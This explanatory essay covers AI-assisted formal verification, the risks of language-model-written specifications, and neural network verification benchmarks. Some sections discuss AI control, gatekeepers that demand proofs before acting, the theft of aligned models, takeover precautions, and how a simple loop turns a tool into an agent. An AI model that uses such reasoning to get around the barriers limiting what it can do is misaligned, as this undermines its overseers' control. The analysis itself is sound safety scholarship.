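An encryption program can run without crashing and still fail to keep messages secret. In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced proofs of properties stronger than freedom from crashes. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) reports that AlphaProof Code, a system of AI agents, verified the core cryptographic protections of Signal, a private messaging service, down to machine instructions.

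Researchers can show on paper that a protocol's design is sound, but a programmer can still get a detail wrong, like the swapped values in Philipp's SSH code. Proofs about the code that implements the protections can catch such errors if the specification includes the right details.

EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) explains that the proofs cover a test program built around Signal's library, libsignal, and only the library's one-to-one sessions and messages. Saying that Google verified Signal would therefore overstate the result.

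The published lengths also differ. Kohli and Chaudhuri give "over three million lines" of Lean, while EconoTimes gives about 6.5 million for the whole study. The figures are compatible because the first is only a lower bound, and they may count different parts of the work, as the various figures for seL4 do. Neither figure measures how much the agents proved, because a proof of a weak property can be longer than a proof of a strong one.

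DeepMind and Anthropic both worked on compiled programs instead of source code. Keles sees this as an advantage because the compiler no longer has to be trustworthy and a single model of the processor works for programs in any language. Philipp's proofs are about source code, so a bug in his unverified compiler could invalidate them.

Even so, Keles calls the remaining trusted base huge. For the Anthropic study, *Pre-QED* lists the models of the processor and of Linux, the Rocq checker, the compiler that built the checker, and the machine it runs on. Suppose the Linux model assumes that new memory contains only zeros. If Linux ever gave the real program memory with old data in it, the theorem would no longer apply to that program. People can test such assumptions, and Keles credits both companies with publishing theirs.

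### What does a proof cost now?

Some of the clearest figures come from cryptographic code. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) reports that agents proved about 5,100 theorems in 125,000 lines of proof. The estimated cost was a few dollars per line of Rust code, though it varied a lot between algorithms. Only 14 proofs had more than 500 lines, which suggests that the problem divided well into small pieces.

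This is far below seL4's half a person-day per line, but the comparison somewhat overstates AI's advantage. Cryptographic routines are short and follow published standards, and their parts interact much less than those of an operating system kernel.

*An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) describes CryptoProver, which took 11.4 hours and $466.99 to verify a library already in use. It did not have to change the library's code, but people had to supply contracts for the main functions and a trusted collection of definitions and arithmetic facts. The proof covers only the portable version of the code. Faster versions, which use special instructions to process several numbers at once, remain unverified, and users who care about speed are likely to run those.

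Philipp estimates that his agents reduced the human time required by a factor of 20 to 40. A junior developer had needed about six weeks, or 240 hours, to implement an encryption scheme called FrodoKEM and prove that the code had no run-time errors. The agents needed about six hours of supervision for comparable work, which gives the factor of 40. Including the time spent on review and on instructions for the agents lowers it to about 20. Philipp calls the comparison, which involves only one developer, illustrative only.

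Only some of the simpler algorithms have proofs that the code computes the right result. For the post-quantum schemes and communication protocols, his agents mostly proved that the code has no run-time errors, a more modest goal that partly explains the savings.

AI can also help reuse old proofs. According to *CompCert4Lean* (2026), agents working in parallel moved CompCert, the verified compiler, from Rocq to Lean in six weeks. The original had taken about six person-years by 2018. The agents had a complete proof to follow, so their task was closer to translation than to writing a new proof.

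Language models do less well on benchmarks than in these projects. The vericoding benchmark, which Bursuc and colleagues published in September 2025, contains 12,504 tasks in which a model must write code from a formal specification and prove that the code meets it. The first success rates were 82% in Dafny, which sends most of the work to an automatic solver; 44% in Verus, a similar tool for Rust; and 27% in Lean. On a sample of the Lean tasks, newer closed American models without extended reasoning have since scored roughly the same as before, and newer open-weight models without it have improved slightly. The projects above gave agents many chances to read errors and try again, which probably explains much of the difference.

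### Donaldson's four problems of scale

Donaldson attributes the limited use of formal methods to the size of proofs, the limits of automatic algorithms, the work of building tools, and the difficulty of assembling teams. AI helps with all four problems to varying degrees.

AI helps most with long proofs. Donaldson cites a study of seL4 and other large developments which suggests that the length of a proof grows with the square of the length of the statement. People found long proofs exhausting to write, especially since a small false lemma near the end could force them to redo earlier work. AI agents can do this work without tiring, but somebody has to pay for the computing. At a fixed price per line of proof, a statement ten times as long would cost a hundred times as much to prove.

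Donaldson expects the limits of algorithms to change less. A model checker that has to explore 10^20 states still has to explore them, no matter how capable the language model that started it. But when a harmless edit makes an automatic proof time out, an agent can adjust the settings and annotations until the proof works again. This could have helped Amazon's engineers, because such failures delayed their deployments. Another limit is that tools that turn code into proof obligations inside a proof assistant had not yet scaled well in Lean or Rocq, according to a June 2026 presentation from Lean (2026).

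Building verification tools now takes much less work. The developers of Coverity, a commercial bug-finding program, first had to handle the many dialects of C that their customers' compilers accepted. Coding agents are good at this sort of tedious work, and Donaldson thinks researchers no longer have much excuse for demonstrating their methods only on toy languages. He is less sure that agents will produce high-quality tools that last for many years.

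AI helps teams learn to write proofs and keep them up to date. Donaldson, who had never used Lean, learned it quickly with a language model's help and proved a substantial result. Agents are also getting good at repairing proofs after the code changes. If this continues, the 1979 argument that verification can't keep up with changing programs will become much weaker. But Donaldson suspects that people who ask a language model whenever they get stuck will learn less deeply. Many more people may be able to produce proofs, but fewer may understand them thoroughly, just as more proofs need expert review.

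### Who checks the specification?

How much money AI saves depends on what a project was spending it on. Proof made up most of the work on seL4, but on New York's Canarsie Line, free proofs would have cut the total cost by just 16%, because engineers spent much more time putting the requirements into formal language. A language model could have drafted the formal requirements too, but railway engineers would still have had to check them.

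Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, give several examples of what can go wrong when a language model writes the specification. One program had to translate a deliberately false piece of arithmetic into Lean, "$3^x = 5$, so $3^{x+2} = 51$". The right answer is 45, since $3^{x+2}$ is nine times $3^x$. The program produced this statement:

$$\text{for every natural number } x,\ \text{if } 3^x = 5 \text{ then } 3^{x+2} = 51$$

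It had added the condition that $x$ is a natural number. No natural number satisfies $3^x = 5$, so the "if" part is never true and the statement holds automatically. Lean would accept a proof of it, although the original claim is false.

Tolmach and Klaus also cite an agent whose graduate-level mathematical statements passed Lean's basic checks 89.5% of the time but had the intended meaning only 60.5% of the time. The gap can be larger for real systems. When researchers asked Claude for a formal model of etcd, a database that keeps copies of its data consistent across several machines, it returned essentially the model from the appendix of a well-known paper on the method etcd uses. That model passed every check but had little to do with etcd's code. Formal models written by leading language models were nearly always grammatically valid but scored only about 46% for agreement with the code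 they described.

Tolmach and Klaus work for Runtime Verification, a company that sells verification services, so they have an interest in arguing that clients still need experts. But their figures come from other researchers, and Philipp had similar trouble. His agent wrote a FrodoKEM routine that always packed two bits into each number, which is correct only for the smallest version of the scheme. All the proofs succeeded, and the routine passed the official tests for the smallest version. Only the tests for the larger versions revealed the mistake.

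Several remedies look promising. Philipp suggests that standards bodies publish machine-readable formal specifications alongside the usual prose. Hundreds of projects could then share one carefully reviewed specification, and a mistake like the one in FrodoKEM would make a proof fail. He also proposes having independent agents write code and tests from the same standard, since they might not all misread it in the same way. Tolmach and Klaus recommend running a formal model and the real program on the same random inputs and comparing the results. These methods work best when a written standard or a working program already exists, and a water company that wants to define the safe commands for its own pumps has neither.

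Keles also argues that "formally verified" has become a much less informative label. When a proof took years, the label usually meant that specialists had chosen a meaningful property and that other specialists had examined it. Now anyone can produce thousands of lines of proof in an afternoon. Keles wants people to state which properties they proved and what they assumed, instead of calling software "formally verified". This would help buyers of infrastructure software, because few of them can judge a specification for themselves.

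### Which infrastructure remains untouched?

The 2026 proofs mostly concern open-source libraries, encryption and compilers. Infrastructure depends on such software, so a safer XML reader or compression routine helps power companies too. But the industrial controllers that open valves and switch circuits usually run proprietary code on specialised equipment. The method Anthropic and Theorem used needs a fuzz harness, and outsiders can't write one for a program they can't obtain.

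Controllers also need different theorems. If a pump must stop within half a second, a proof that its software never crashes isn't enough, because the software could still respond too late. Engineers would have to model the processor's timing, network delays and the pump itself. AI could help write these models, but engineers would still need measurements from the actual plant.

Verified software can still be insecure if it is misconfigured, even though the proof holds. Amazon proved that its authorization engine applies each customer's rules correctly, but if a customer writes a rule that admits everyone, the engine will admit everyone. Engineers could also verify the configuration, for example by proving that a utility's firewall rules, taken together, never let an outsider reach its pumps. They would need the complete current rules and a reliable map of the network, and they would have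 to repeat the check whenever either changed.

Hardware is another gap. A machine-code proof depends on a mathematical description of the processor, and these are still incomplete. The Lean presentation describes Kraken, a model of the x64 processors common in PCs and servers. Work on Kraken began only after a workshop in December 2025. It is intended for sequential software that uses common registers and memory, so it doesn't cover everything the processor can do. Even a complete description would not reveal a manufacturing fault or an altered chip.

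The size of existing systems also matters. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* outlines two kinds of bet for funders. They could try to advance AI until it can verify programs of more than a million lines, which might fail but would bring huge benefits if it worked. Or they could use existing tools to verify widely used programs of under 200,000 lines, with concrete plans for adoption. The second bet fits the 2026 results better, because it needs little new research and verifying a single library can protect many operators. Its adoption plans also address inertia, which may leave verified code unused for years even if proofs become easier to produce.

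### When an assumption fails

Proofs about encryption software usually depend on an assumption that no programmer can check. A proof can show that the code computes a particular algorithm, and cryptographers can then argue that anyone who breaks the algorithm could also solve a certain mathematical problem. But for the algorithms in common use, nobody has proved that the problem is hard. People rely on these algorithms because many mathematicians have tried to solve the underlying problems and failed.

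Such a record can end suddenly. In 2022 Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven broke SIKE, an encryption scheme that was still a candidate to become an American standard for resisting quantum computers. The idea behind SIKE had survived about a decade of study, but their attack recovered a key for SIKE's smallest version in about an hour on a single processor core.

Proving that a program correctly implements an encryption algorithm rules out mistakes in the code, but not weaknesses in the algorithm. If an attacker learns to break the algorithm, all the verified programs that use it stop protecting secrets at once, even though their proofs remain valid, and more proofs about the same code would not help.

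Operators then need to know which of their systems use the broken algorithm and have a way to replace it. An up-to-date published list of assumptions makes finding those systems much easier. A gateway that accepts software updates might need only a new component and a new proof, which AI can now supply cheaply. A controller with the algorithm built into its chip may need a visit from an engineer, and some infrastructure has thousands of such devices in remote places.

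## What is the case against counting it?

Cheaper proofs make verified infrastructure more likely, but they don't settle whether building it is AI safety work. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, one of the best-informed sceptics, maintains Hypothesis, a free library that about a million developers use to test programs against general properties with random inputs. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk he gave in a personal capacity, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) called verification an important part of a portfolio of safety methods, but objected that many papers promise far too much for it.

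### The model stays the same

The electricity company that Thapa and colleagues imagined could verify all its conventional software and still get unsafe advice from its AI assistant. The proofs would all remain valid because none of them covers the assistant. If AI safety means making AI systems behave well, it seems odd to include work whose results would be the same whether the assistant was trustworthy or treacherous.

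Commenters argued about this in early 2025 under Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. Ammann, who now directs the Safeguarded AI programme, was defending proposals to use an AI system's output only if a proof shows that it is safe relative to a formal model of the world. She conceded that this would not suit chatbots, because natural language is too open for anyone to specify safety formally. But she thought the approach would be a very big deal even if it only secured critical software, because rogue people and rogue AI systems could then do less damage.

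In the opening comment, which also appears in *All of Zac Hatfield-Dodds's Comments + Replies*, Hatfield-Dodds first argued that advocates switch between two positions. They choose closed, well-understood domains when they discuss whether guarantees are feasible, but appeal to the dangers of current or near-future AI when they explain why guarantees matter. A commenter answered that most of the programme was immature but that the software security part was worth saving. Someone, almost certainly Hatfield-Dodds, replied that better software security "would be great", but "it's not really an AI safety agenda", though security can of course be part of one. The reply refers readers to "point #1 above", and the numbered points were his.

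One commenter agreed that software security isn't a direct AI safety agenda, but said that it helps with AI control, which means preventing an AI system from doing damage even if its goals are bad. Another described a company that builds a fairly well-aligned AI powerful enough to help slow a dangerous race towards superintelligence. If a hostile state stole a copy and used it for the opposite purpose, the plan would fail, however well the company had trained the model. This commenter thought that the leading companies were nowhere near able to keep out a determined state, and concluded that "computer security is inescapably connected to AI safety".

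*Part 1 direct help with AI info and computer security* makes a similar argument. Even an aligned system is safe in practice only if attackers can't steal it and it can't find security holes in the computers around it. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano went further, writing in a passage quoted in *Parallels between the AI safety mindset and the security mindset* that every alignment problem is a security problem and vice versa, partly because an AI system's code, hardware and rewards should withstand adversaries. He was suggesting where to look for present-day analogies to future problems. His remark works better for that purpose than as a definition, because a memory error in an XML reader is a security problem that nobody would call an alignment problem.

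I think AI control is the best of these replies because it shows that the objection excludes too much. Control doesn't change a model's goals, yet many people who worry about misaligned AI work on it, so AI safety can't require changing the model. But the replies about control and theft apply mainly to the computers where AI systems run. They concern software that contains an AI system or keeps thieves out, and a water company's pump controller does neither. The case for counting the pump controller still depends on the resilience argument, that it will withstand attackers who use AI.

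### One loop away from an agent

Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports using AI to write verified software, but he denies that it can replace work on AI safety. Some people hope that verified software could make general AI unnecessary. Developers would use AI to write many specialised programs and prove each one correct, instead of deploying one system that attempts everything.

One of his reasons is that he doesn't expect explicitly written software to outperform machine learning at the things machine learning does best. He would gladly use such software wherever it performs better. But companies will still want machine learning for everything else, such as understanding a customer's complaint over a bad phone line, and somebody has to deal with the risks of those uses.

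Hatfield-Dodds also thinks that "tool AI", which only answers questions, is unstable. Suppose a tool can output the best command for a pump in a form that the pump's computer can execute. A programmer can write a few lines of code that read the tank's level, query the tool, send its answer to the pump and repeat. This loop, which he calls "trivial", turns the tool into an agent. Proving that the tool's code is correct would not stop anyone from adding the loop.

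Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote the original paper on Guaranteed Safe AI, answered the talk under Ammann's post. He would keep machine learning but put a gatekeeper, like those in ARIA's original plan, between a powerful AI system and the world. He doesn't dispute that people can easily turn tools into agents, so in *All of Steve_Omohundro's Comments + Replies* he argues that infrastructure should refuse an AI's requests unless the AI proves that they obey rules people have set. The pump would then reject any command without a proof that the level stays below 95, whether a person or a loop had sent it.

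That works for the pump because somebody can write down the rule, but it does little for the customer's complaint. One commenter asked what fraction of economically valuable work has formally checkable answers, and nobody gave an estimate. Ammann's own list of suitable uses includes electrical grids, supply chains and research processes. These make up a substantial share of the economy, but the list leaves out much of what people now ask language models to do.

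So Hatfield-Dodds is right that verified software can't replace work on general AI. But his argument doesn't count against adding verified infrastructure to that work, and the point about the loop supports doing so. If anyone can turn a tool into an agent, safety can't depend on people using the tool as its developers intended, so some of the protection has to be in the things an agent could damage.

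### Someone else would pay for it

A funder with a limited AI safety budget should consider what would happen without the grant, and companies such as Amazon, Anthropic and Google DeepMind already pay for a lot of verification. Harmonic, an American company whose models write proofs in Lean, also raised $100 million from investors in July 2025 and another $120 million that November. It focuses mainly on mathematics, but proofs about software require much of the same skill. ARIA reasoned similarly when it cancelled its machine learning research.

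However, these companies mostly verified software that they run themselves or that shows off their models. Neither motive gives them much reason to verify the controller in a small town's waterworks. In an essay collected under *Entries Tagged "computer security"* on his blog, the security writer Bruce Schneier writes that internet-connected industrial devices, including those in power grids, pipelines and chemical plants, are particularly vulnerable to AI tools that find flaws. He expects attackers to concentrate on open-source software at first, because flaws are easier to find when the source code is public. But he believes the tools will soon work on shipped products without their source code. An attacker could then buy a controller and study it for flaws, while a researcher who found the same flaw would still need the manufacturer's help to get a repaired version installed.

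Open-source software has a different problem. Everyone benefits from it, but no single user has much reason to pay. *Patching all security relevant open source software* discusses a plan for AI companies' internal systems to fix every findable flaw in the programs that the internet depends on, as a precaution against an AI takeover. It estimates a cost of about $1.9 billion, with a 90% range from $31 million to $168 billion, and finds it unclear who would be willing to pay. The top of that range is more than 5,000 times the bottom, so the estimate is of little use for planning a budget. It also covers patching rather than formal verification. Still, the middle figure is far more than ARIA's £20 million call.

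Buyers may also have an outdated view of the threat. Tony Hoare, one of the founders of the field, wrote in 1995 that the world did not suffer significantly from the kind of problem his research was meant to solve. If AI is now multiplying attackers, a company that still acts on that assessment will spend too little. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) grants that people will pay for safety as AI enters more critical uses, but points out that markets and institutions adapt more slowly than AI improves. It discusses AI safety in general, but the point applies even more to infrastructure operators, who can need months to install a patch. Omohundro is more pessimistic, and thinks society is unlikely to replace its insecure controllers for power grids and trains until some big event forces it to.

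If industry will eventually do the work anyway, a grant only makes it happen sooner. Suppose a £5 million grant pays for a verified gateway that prevents £2 million of damage a year for ten years. If nobody else would build it, the grant prevents £20 million of damage. If a company would have built it two years later, the grant prevents only £4 million, which is less than it cost. The objection is therefore strong for cloud services and popular encryption software, whose owners have money and reasons to act quickly. It is much weaker for old industrial equipment and for shared components that many small operators need but none can afford.

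### Proof checkers as a training signal

More worryingly, this work might speed up AI development. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. This requires a way to judge success. A proof checker does this automatically, and it is faster, cheaper and much harder to fool than human judges.

Ammann writes that language models trained with feedback from proof assistants raised the success rate on miniF2F, a set of competition mathematics problems in formal language, from 26% to 63% in about a year. She presents this as good news for cybersecurity, because such models could make verification cheap. Someone who wants AI progress to slow down could cite the same figures as bad news, because a model that learns to reason carefully about programs will probably get better at other things too. They could object for the same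 reason to Dalrymple's hope that AI companies will train on his programme's tools.

But rapid progress in AI reasoning did not depend on proof checkers, although they clearly helped. AI developers have other ways to reward correct reasoning. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, trained its R1 model largely by checking its final answers to mathematics problems against known answers and by running tests on its code. In 2024 Google DeepMind reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad with a system that had learned by writing proofs in Lean. A year later, both Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal standard with models that wrote their proofs in ordinary prose.

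The advantage of a sound proof checker over ordinary tests should grow as tasks become harder. When correct attempts are rare, most answers that pass a weak check are wrong, so training on them would mostly reinforce mistakes. A sound checker avoids this, although a model can still be rewarded for proving a badly written statement.

How strongly this objection applies to a project depends on what the project produces. A water utility that installs a verified firewall adds almost nothing to training data, but a programme that builds better checkers and thousands of new proof problems might add a lot. The objection counts most against the projects that do best on the method test, because they are also the most likely to make models more capable.

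Supporters answer that the capability favours defence. Ammann argues that verified software might let defenders stop competing with attackers over bugs altogether. She also thinks AI skilled in formal methods needn't bring a sudden leap in capability, because these skills have been improving gradually.

The results of 2026 support her only in part. Claude's proof attempts also exposed bugs, and an attacker could use a similarly skilled model to find bugs in unverified software. The attacker benefits as soon as the model is available, but the defender has to finish the proof and then persuade operators to install the result. Better proof-writing models would therefore help attackers first in sectors like infrastructure that are slow to adopt anything new.

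### Where would it stop?

If a verified firewall counts as AI safety work because some attackers use AI, then so does changing the factory password on the system behind it. Criminals also use AI for fraud, so a bank's whole security budget might qualify. An AI company could count its routine security spending as a contribution to AI safety, and a donor who wanted to support AI safety would learn almost nothing from the label.

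Richard Ren and colleagues studied a related problem in *Safetywashing* (2024), whose title refers to presenting ordinary progress in AI capabilities as progress in safety. They used tests of general ability to give each of many language models a single capability score, then measured how closely those scores correlated with the models' results on safety benchmarks. The correlation was strong for several popular safety benchmarks, so a company could improve its results on them just by building a more capable model. Ren and colleagues proposed that machine learning researchers reserve the term "AI safety" for goals they can separate empirically from general capability.

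That standard would probably exclude research on teaching models to write proofs, since this skill is likely to improve along with other kinds of reasoning. It doesn't help classify work on the firewall, which isn't a model and has no capability score. The standard may also be too strict. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition, published a year later, requires only that a project aim to reduce harm from AI. The argument about slow institutions in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* also applies here, because something that improves as models become more capable may still not improve soon enough.

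One could instead give the firewall another name. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) applies the engineers' distinction between safety and security to AI. It argues that the two fields have different foundations and methods, and that using the words loosely makes it harder to match techniques to risks. The nuclear industry has long made this division, with separate negotiations, rules and information-sharing habits for accidents and malicious acts. In 2023 the International Atomic Energy Agency suggested that the two communities would gain from working together more, so separate names have a drawback.

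The division would also split formal verification. For example, the proof about an agent's payments covers both accidental errors and planted instructions, so a single theorem would belong to two fields.

A better criterion would count verification as AI safety work if what it proves limits what an AI system can compute, reach or do, or who can take it. This is close to the object test, but it also covers the barriers around a model. It would include a server for language models, a sandbox for agents and a permission system. It would exclude the bank's security budget, the factory password and most firewalls, even those bought out of fear of AI.

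Some cases near this line are awkward. If a utility lets an AI agent send commands to its pumps, a firewall between the agent and the pumps counts because it limits what the agent can do. The same firewall would not count at a utility with no such agent, although both utilities might face the same attackers. That seems tolerable as long as nobody treats the label as a measure of importance.

### Three questions in one dispute

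The central comment in the 2025 exchange was that better software security would be great but isn't really an AI safety agenda. These claims are compatible because whether work is valuable and whether it counts as AI safety are different questions. A third question, about funding, is related to both.

Defining "AI safety" means deciding how to divide up a field so that people can find each other's work and understand what a grant is for. The objections that verification leaves models unchanged and that the label would cover everything are about this definition. Even if both are right, protecting water supplies is just as worthwhile.

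Whether a project deserves AI safety money depends on how much harm from AI it prevents, how soon someone else would have done it, and whether it makes dangerous models more capable. So a donor could decide that a verified gateway isn't AI safety work and still fund it because it prevents more damage from AI than the other grant applications. The donor could also turn down a verified sandbox, which clearly is AI safety work, because an AI company was about to build the same thing.

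Formal verification has benefits beyond AI safety, so whether it is worth doing is a broader question than whether it counts as AI safety work. The engineers of Paris metro line 14 had good reasons to verify their software in 1998, and a water company may have equally good ones today even if all its attackers are human. But an AI safety fund that counts the benefits unrelated to AI in full will pay for projects that a transport ministry or a water regulator should have paid for.

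## Can a trained neural network be formally verified?

Neural network verification means proving that a trained network's output stays within stated bounds for every input in a stated set. Unlike a proof about a pump's firewall, it covers the AI model itself. Hatfield-Dodds thinks verification is hopeless for the models people worry about. In the same talk, he called model weights "completely intractable to reason about" and said that even a few billion of them, which he considers a very small model, are far more than verification tools can usefully handle. He is right about language models, but solvers now routinely prove useful properties of smaller networks, including some designed for power grids.

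### What there is to prove

A neural network is a function $f$ that turns one list of numbers into another. A verifier takes the network, a set $X$ of inputs and a condition $P$ on the output, and tries to prove that

$$P(f(x)) \text{ holds for every } x \in X.$$

*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) states the same problem in reverse, by defining a set of unsafe outputs that the network must not produce for any input in $X$. $X$ is usually infinite. For instance, it might contain every picture in which each pixel differs from a given photograph by at most one level of brightness, and $P$ might require that the network still classifies each picture as a stop sign. If the network violates $P$, some picture in $X$ is a counterexample, and anyone can confirm it by running the network on that picture.

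The arithmetic inside a network is mostly simple. Each unit multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by weights, adds them up with a constant, and applies a fixed function to the total. A very common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which returns a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$$

Without the ReLUs, the network would be one linear formula, and its highest and lowest values would be easy to find. The ReLUs make the formula depend on which units are on (passing their input through) and which are off (returning zero). A network with 300 ReLUs has up to $2^{300}$ combinations, or about $10^{90}$, and each can have a different formula.

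### Why exact answers can be so hard to find

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) gives a strong reason to doubt that any method can avoid going through the combinations for every network. It shows that a verifier for ReLU networks could also solve any 3-SAT puzzle. These puzzles give a list of clauses, each made of three statements joined by "or", and ask whether all the clauses can be true together.

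The translation is short. Write 1 for true and 0 for false. For a clause "$a$ or $b$ or $c$", the network computes

$$1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - a - b - c),$$

which is 1 if at least one of the three is true and 0 if none is. "Not $a$" is simply $1 - a$. The last unit adds up the results for all $n$ clauses, so its output can reach $n$ only if the puzzle has a solution. A fast way to verify every ReLU network would therefore be a fast way to solve every 3-SAT puzzle, which nobody has found. Computer scientists call such problems NP-complete.

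The original proof had flaws. A network's inputs can take any value between 0 and 1, and the part meant to exclude values such as 0.5 fails to do so. Sälzer and Lange repaired the argument in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022) and showed that the problem remains NP-hard for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output.

All this concerns the worst case. Training doesn't normally produce networks that encode logic puzzles, so many real networks could be much easier to verify, and some are.

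### Bounds, relaxations and branches

Solvers save work by calculating bounds that cover many combinations at once. Take a network with two inputs and two ReLUs:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \qquad y = h_1 - h_2$$

Let $x_1$ lie between 1 and 2 and $x_2$ between 0 and 1. The claim to prove is that $y$ is never below −0.5.

The method that takes the least computation, interval bounds, calculates a lower and an upper bound for each unit in turn. The sum $x_1 + x_2$ lies between 1 and 3, and the difference $x_1 - x_2$ between 0 and 2. Neither can be negative, so the ReLUs leave both unchanged. The bounds on $y$ are then $1 - 2 = -1$ and $3 - 0 = 3$. Since −1 is below −0.5, interval bounds can't prove the claim.

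But $y$ never gets near −1. For $h_1$ to be 1, $x_1$ must be 1, and for $h_2$ to be 2, $x_1$ must be 2. Interval bounds lose the information that both units depend on the same inputs. A solver that keeps the variables as symbols finds that

$$y = (x_1 + x_2) - (x_1 - x_2) = 2x_2,$$

so $y$ lies between 0 and 2, and the claim is true.

This was easy because both ReLUs were always on. Now let $x_1$ range from 0 to 2. The difference $x_1 - x_2$ can be anything from −1 to 2, so the second ReLU is sometimes on and sometimes off, and no single formula fits. One answer is linear relaxation, which encloses the bent graph of the ReLU between straight lines. When $z$ is between −1 and 2, $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ is never above the line $\tfrac{2}{3}(z + 1)$. Putting this line in place of $h_2$ gives

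$$y \;\ge\; (x_1 + x_2) - \tfrac{2}{3}(x_1 - x_2 + 1) \;=\; \tfrac{1}{3}x_1 + \tfrac{5}{3}x_2 - \tfrac{2}{3} \;\ge\; -\tfrac{2}{3}.$$

Intervals would have given −2, so this is much better, but −2/3 is still slightly too low.

The solver can then split the problem at the unit where the bound is too loose. If $x_1 \ge x_2$, the unit is on and $y = 2x_2$, which is at least 0. If $x_1 < x_2$, the unit is off and $y = x_1 + x_2$, which is also at least 0. Both branches satisfy the claim, so it holds everywhere. Relaxing, splitting where the bound is too loose and relaxing again is called branch and bound. In the worst case it still checks every combination of on and off units, but one good bound can often prove the claim for millions of them at once.

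A solver that runs out of time returns "unknown". Most verifiers for large networks can also return this result, because they are sound but can't prove every true claim.

### Advice for avoiding a collision

The classic success concerns ACAS Xu, a system that tells an unmanned aircraft which way to turn to avoid another aircraft. An early version looked up its advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, which was a lot of memory for certified aircraft equipment. To replace the table, its developers trained 45 small networks that together needed less than three megabytes. Each network takes the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds, and scores five pieces of advice: weak left turn, strong left turn, weak right turn, strong right turn and "clear of conflict".

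Engineers had tested an earlier system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. But the networks accept a continuous range of distances and angles, so a dangerous answer could lie between any two tested points. Katz and colleagues wrote a solver to check ten properties over whole regions of inputs. Two of these properties require that a network never advise "clear of conflict" in certain situations where the other aircraft is directly ahead, and the solver proved both for all 42 networks it checked. Checking another property, about a distant and slower aircraft, took about 110 hours for 41 networks, and the solver ran out of time on four more. Two of the best-known general-purpose solvers could not solve any of eight simpler problems in four hours each, while the new solver solved each one within 93 seconds.

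Some properties were false. In one case, the solver found a situation where a network's advice differed from the table's. Simulations had also suggested this, and the team decided to have the network retrained. Another property required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring advice when the other aircraft is far away. It failed for 35 of the 36 networks for which the solver reached a result, but the team judged this acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice.

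Verifiers have improved rapidly since then. The yearly competition VNN-COMP compares them on the same questions and on computers of equal cost. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools answered all 186 questions about the ACAS Xu networks, with a limit of 116 seconds per question, including the one property that the 2017 solver could not settle at all. Faster hardware explains part of the improvement, since the new tools run on graphics processors.

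### The 2026 competition

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams took part that year. Eleven entered the 2026 competition. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear relaxation with branch and bound. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track (94%), either proving the property or finding a counterexample. Vibecheck, which its developers had Claude Code write over two months, came second with 3,108.

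The overall rate hides large differences between tasks:

| Task | Weights in each network | Average time limit | Questions | Settled by the winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 186 | 100% |
| Screening sentences for a chatbot | 4,000 | 20 seconds | 1,080 | 100% |
| Running a power grid | 4,000 to 680,000 | 10 minutes | 69 | 99% |
| Sorting photographs into 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 100 seconds | 200 | 80% |
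| Recognising objects (VGG-16) | 138 million | 20 minutes | 18 | 100% |
| Recognising objects (small transformers) | 68,000 to 76,000 | 100 seconds | 200 | 62% |

The power grid task matters most for infrastructure. Its networks predict how to run generators when demand changes, which operators otherwise calculate with an optimisation program. The task is to determine whether the predictions could badly violate the grid's physical constraints, such as limits on voltage or on the power a line can carry. The winner proved 62 properties and found six counterexamples. The task's variations in demand don't exactly follow physical laws, so the proofs cover a simplified version of the problem. Even so, an engineer could use results like these to decide whether a network's predictions are fit to guide control room operators.

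A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGG-16 has about 1,800 times as many weights as the small transformers, yet the winner settled every question about it. One reason is that in some VGG-16 questions only a single pixel changes, which leaves most of the network's units firmly on or off, so the solver has few of them to split. The transformer questions let every pixel change. The transformer set also excludes questions that a basic relaxation could already prove, so 62% understates how often the winner would succeed on questions picked at random.

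Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer questions. This would be a breakthrough if the proofs were reliable, but the organisers had no good way to check them. The question-setters had removed nearly every case with a known counterexample, and they warn that their benchmark may therefore fail to expose unsound tools. A program that answered "safe" to every question would have got the same score. ACT also received ten penalties for wrong or unsupported answers on other tasks.

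### Errors in the verifier and in the arithmetic

The competition gives 10 points for a correct answer and takes away 150 for a wrong one. Eight of the 13 tools lost points for wrong answers, including the winner, which made one error. These tools are large programs built for speed, and most lack a small trusted kernel like a proof assistant's. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require every claim of safety to come with a proof that a separate program can check.

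Researchers test the solvers on networks with known answers. One benchmark turns 100 logic puzzles, half of them unsolvable, into networks, much as the 2017 proof did. The winner's error occurred on another benchmark, which hides counterexamples where the usual searches tend to miss them.

A solver can also be right about the mathematics and wrong about the machine. Most solvers treat a network's numbers as real numbers, with unlimited precision, but computers round them. With ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, the numbers a computer can represent near 100 million are 8 apart. Suppose a network computes

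$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x + 10^8) - 10^8$$

for $x$ between 1 and 3. Over the real numbers $y$ equals $x$, so a solver can easily prove that $y$ is at least 1. On the computer, $x + 10^8$ rounds to $10^8$ and $y$ comes out as 0. The theorem is true of the mathematical function and false of the program for every single input.

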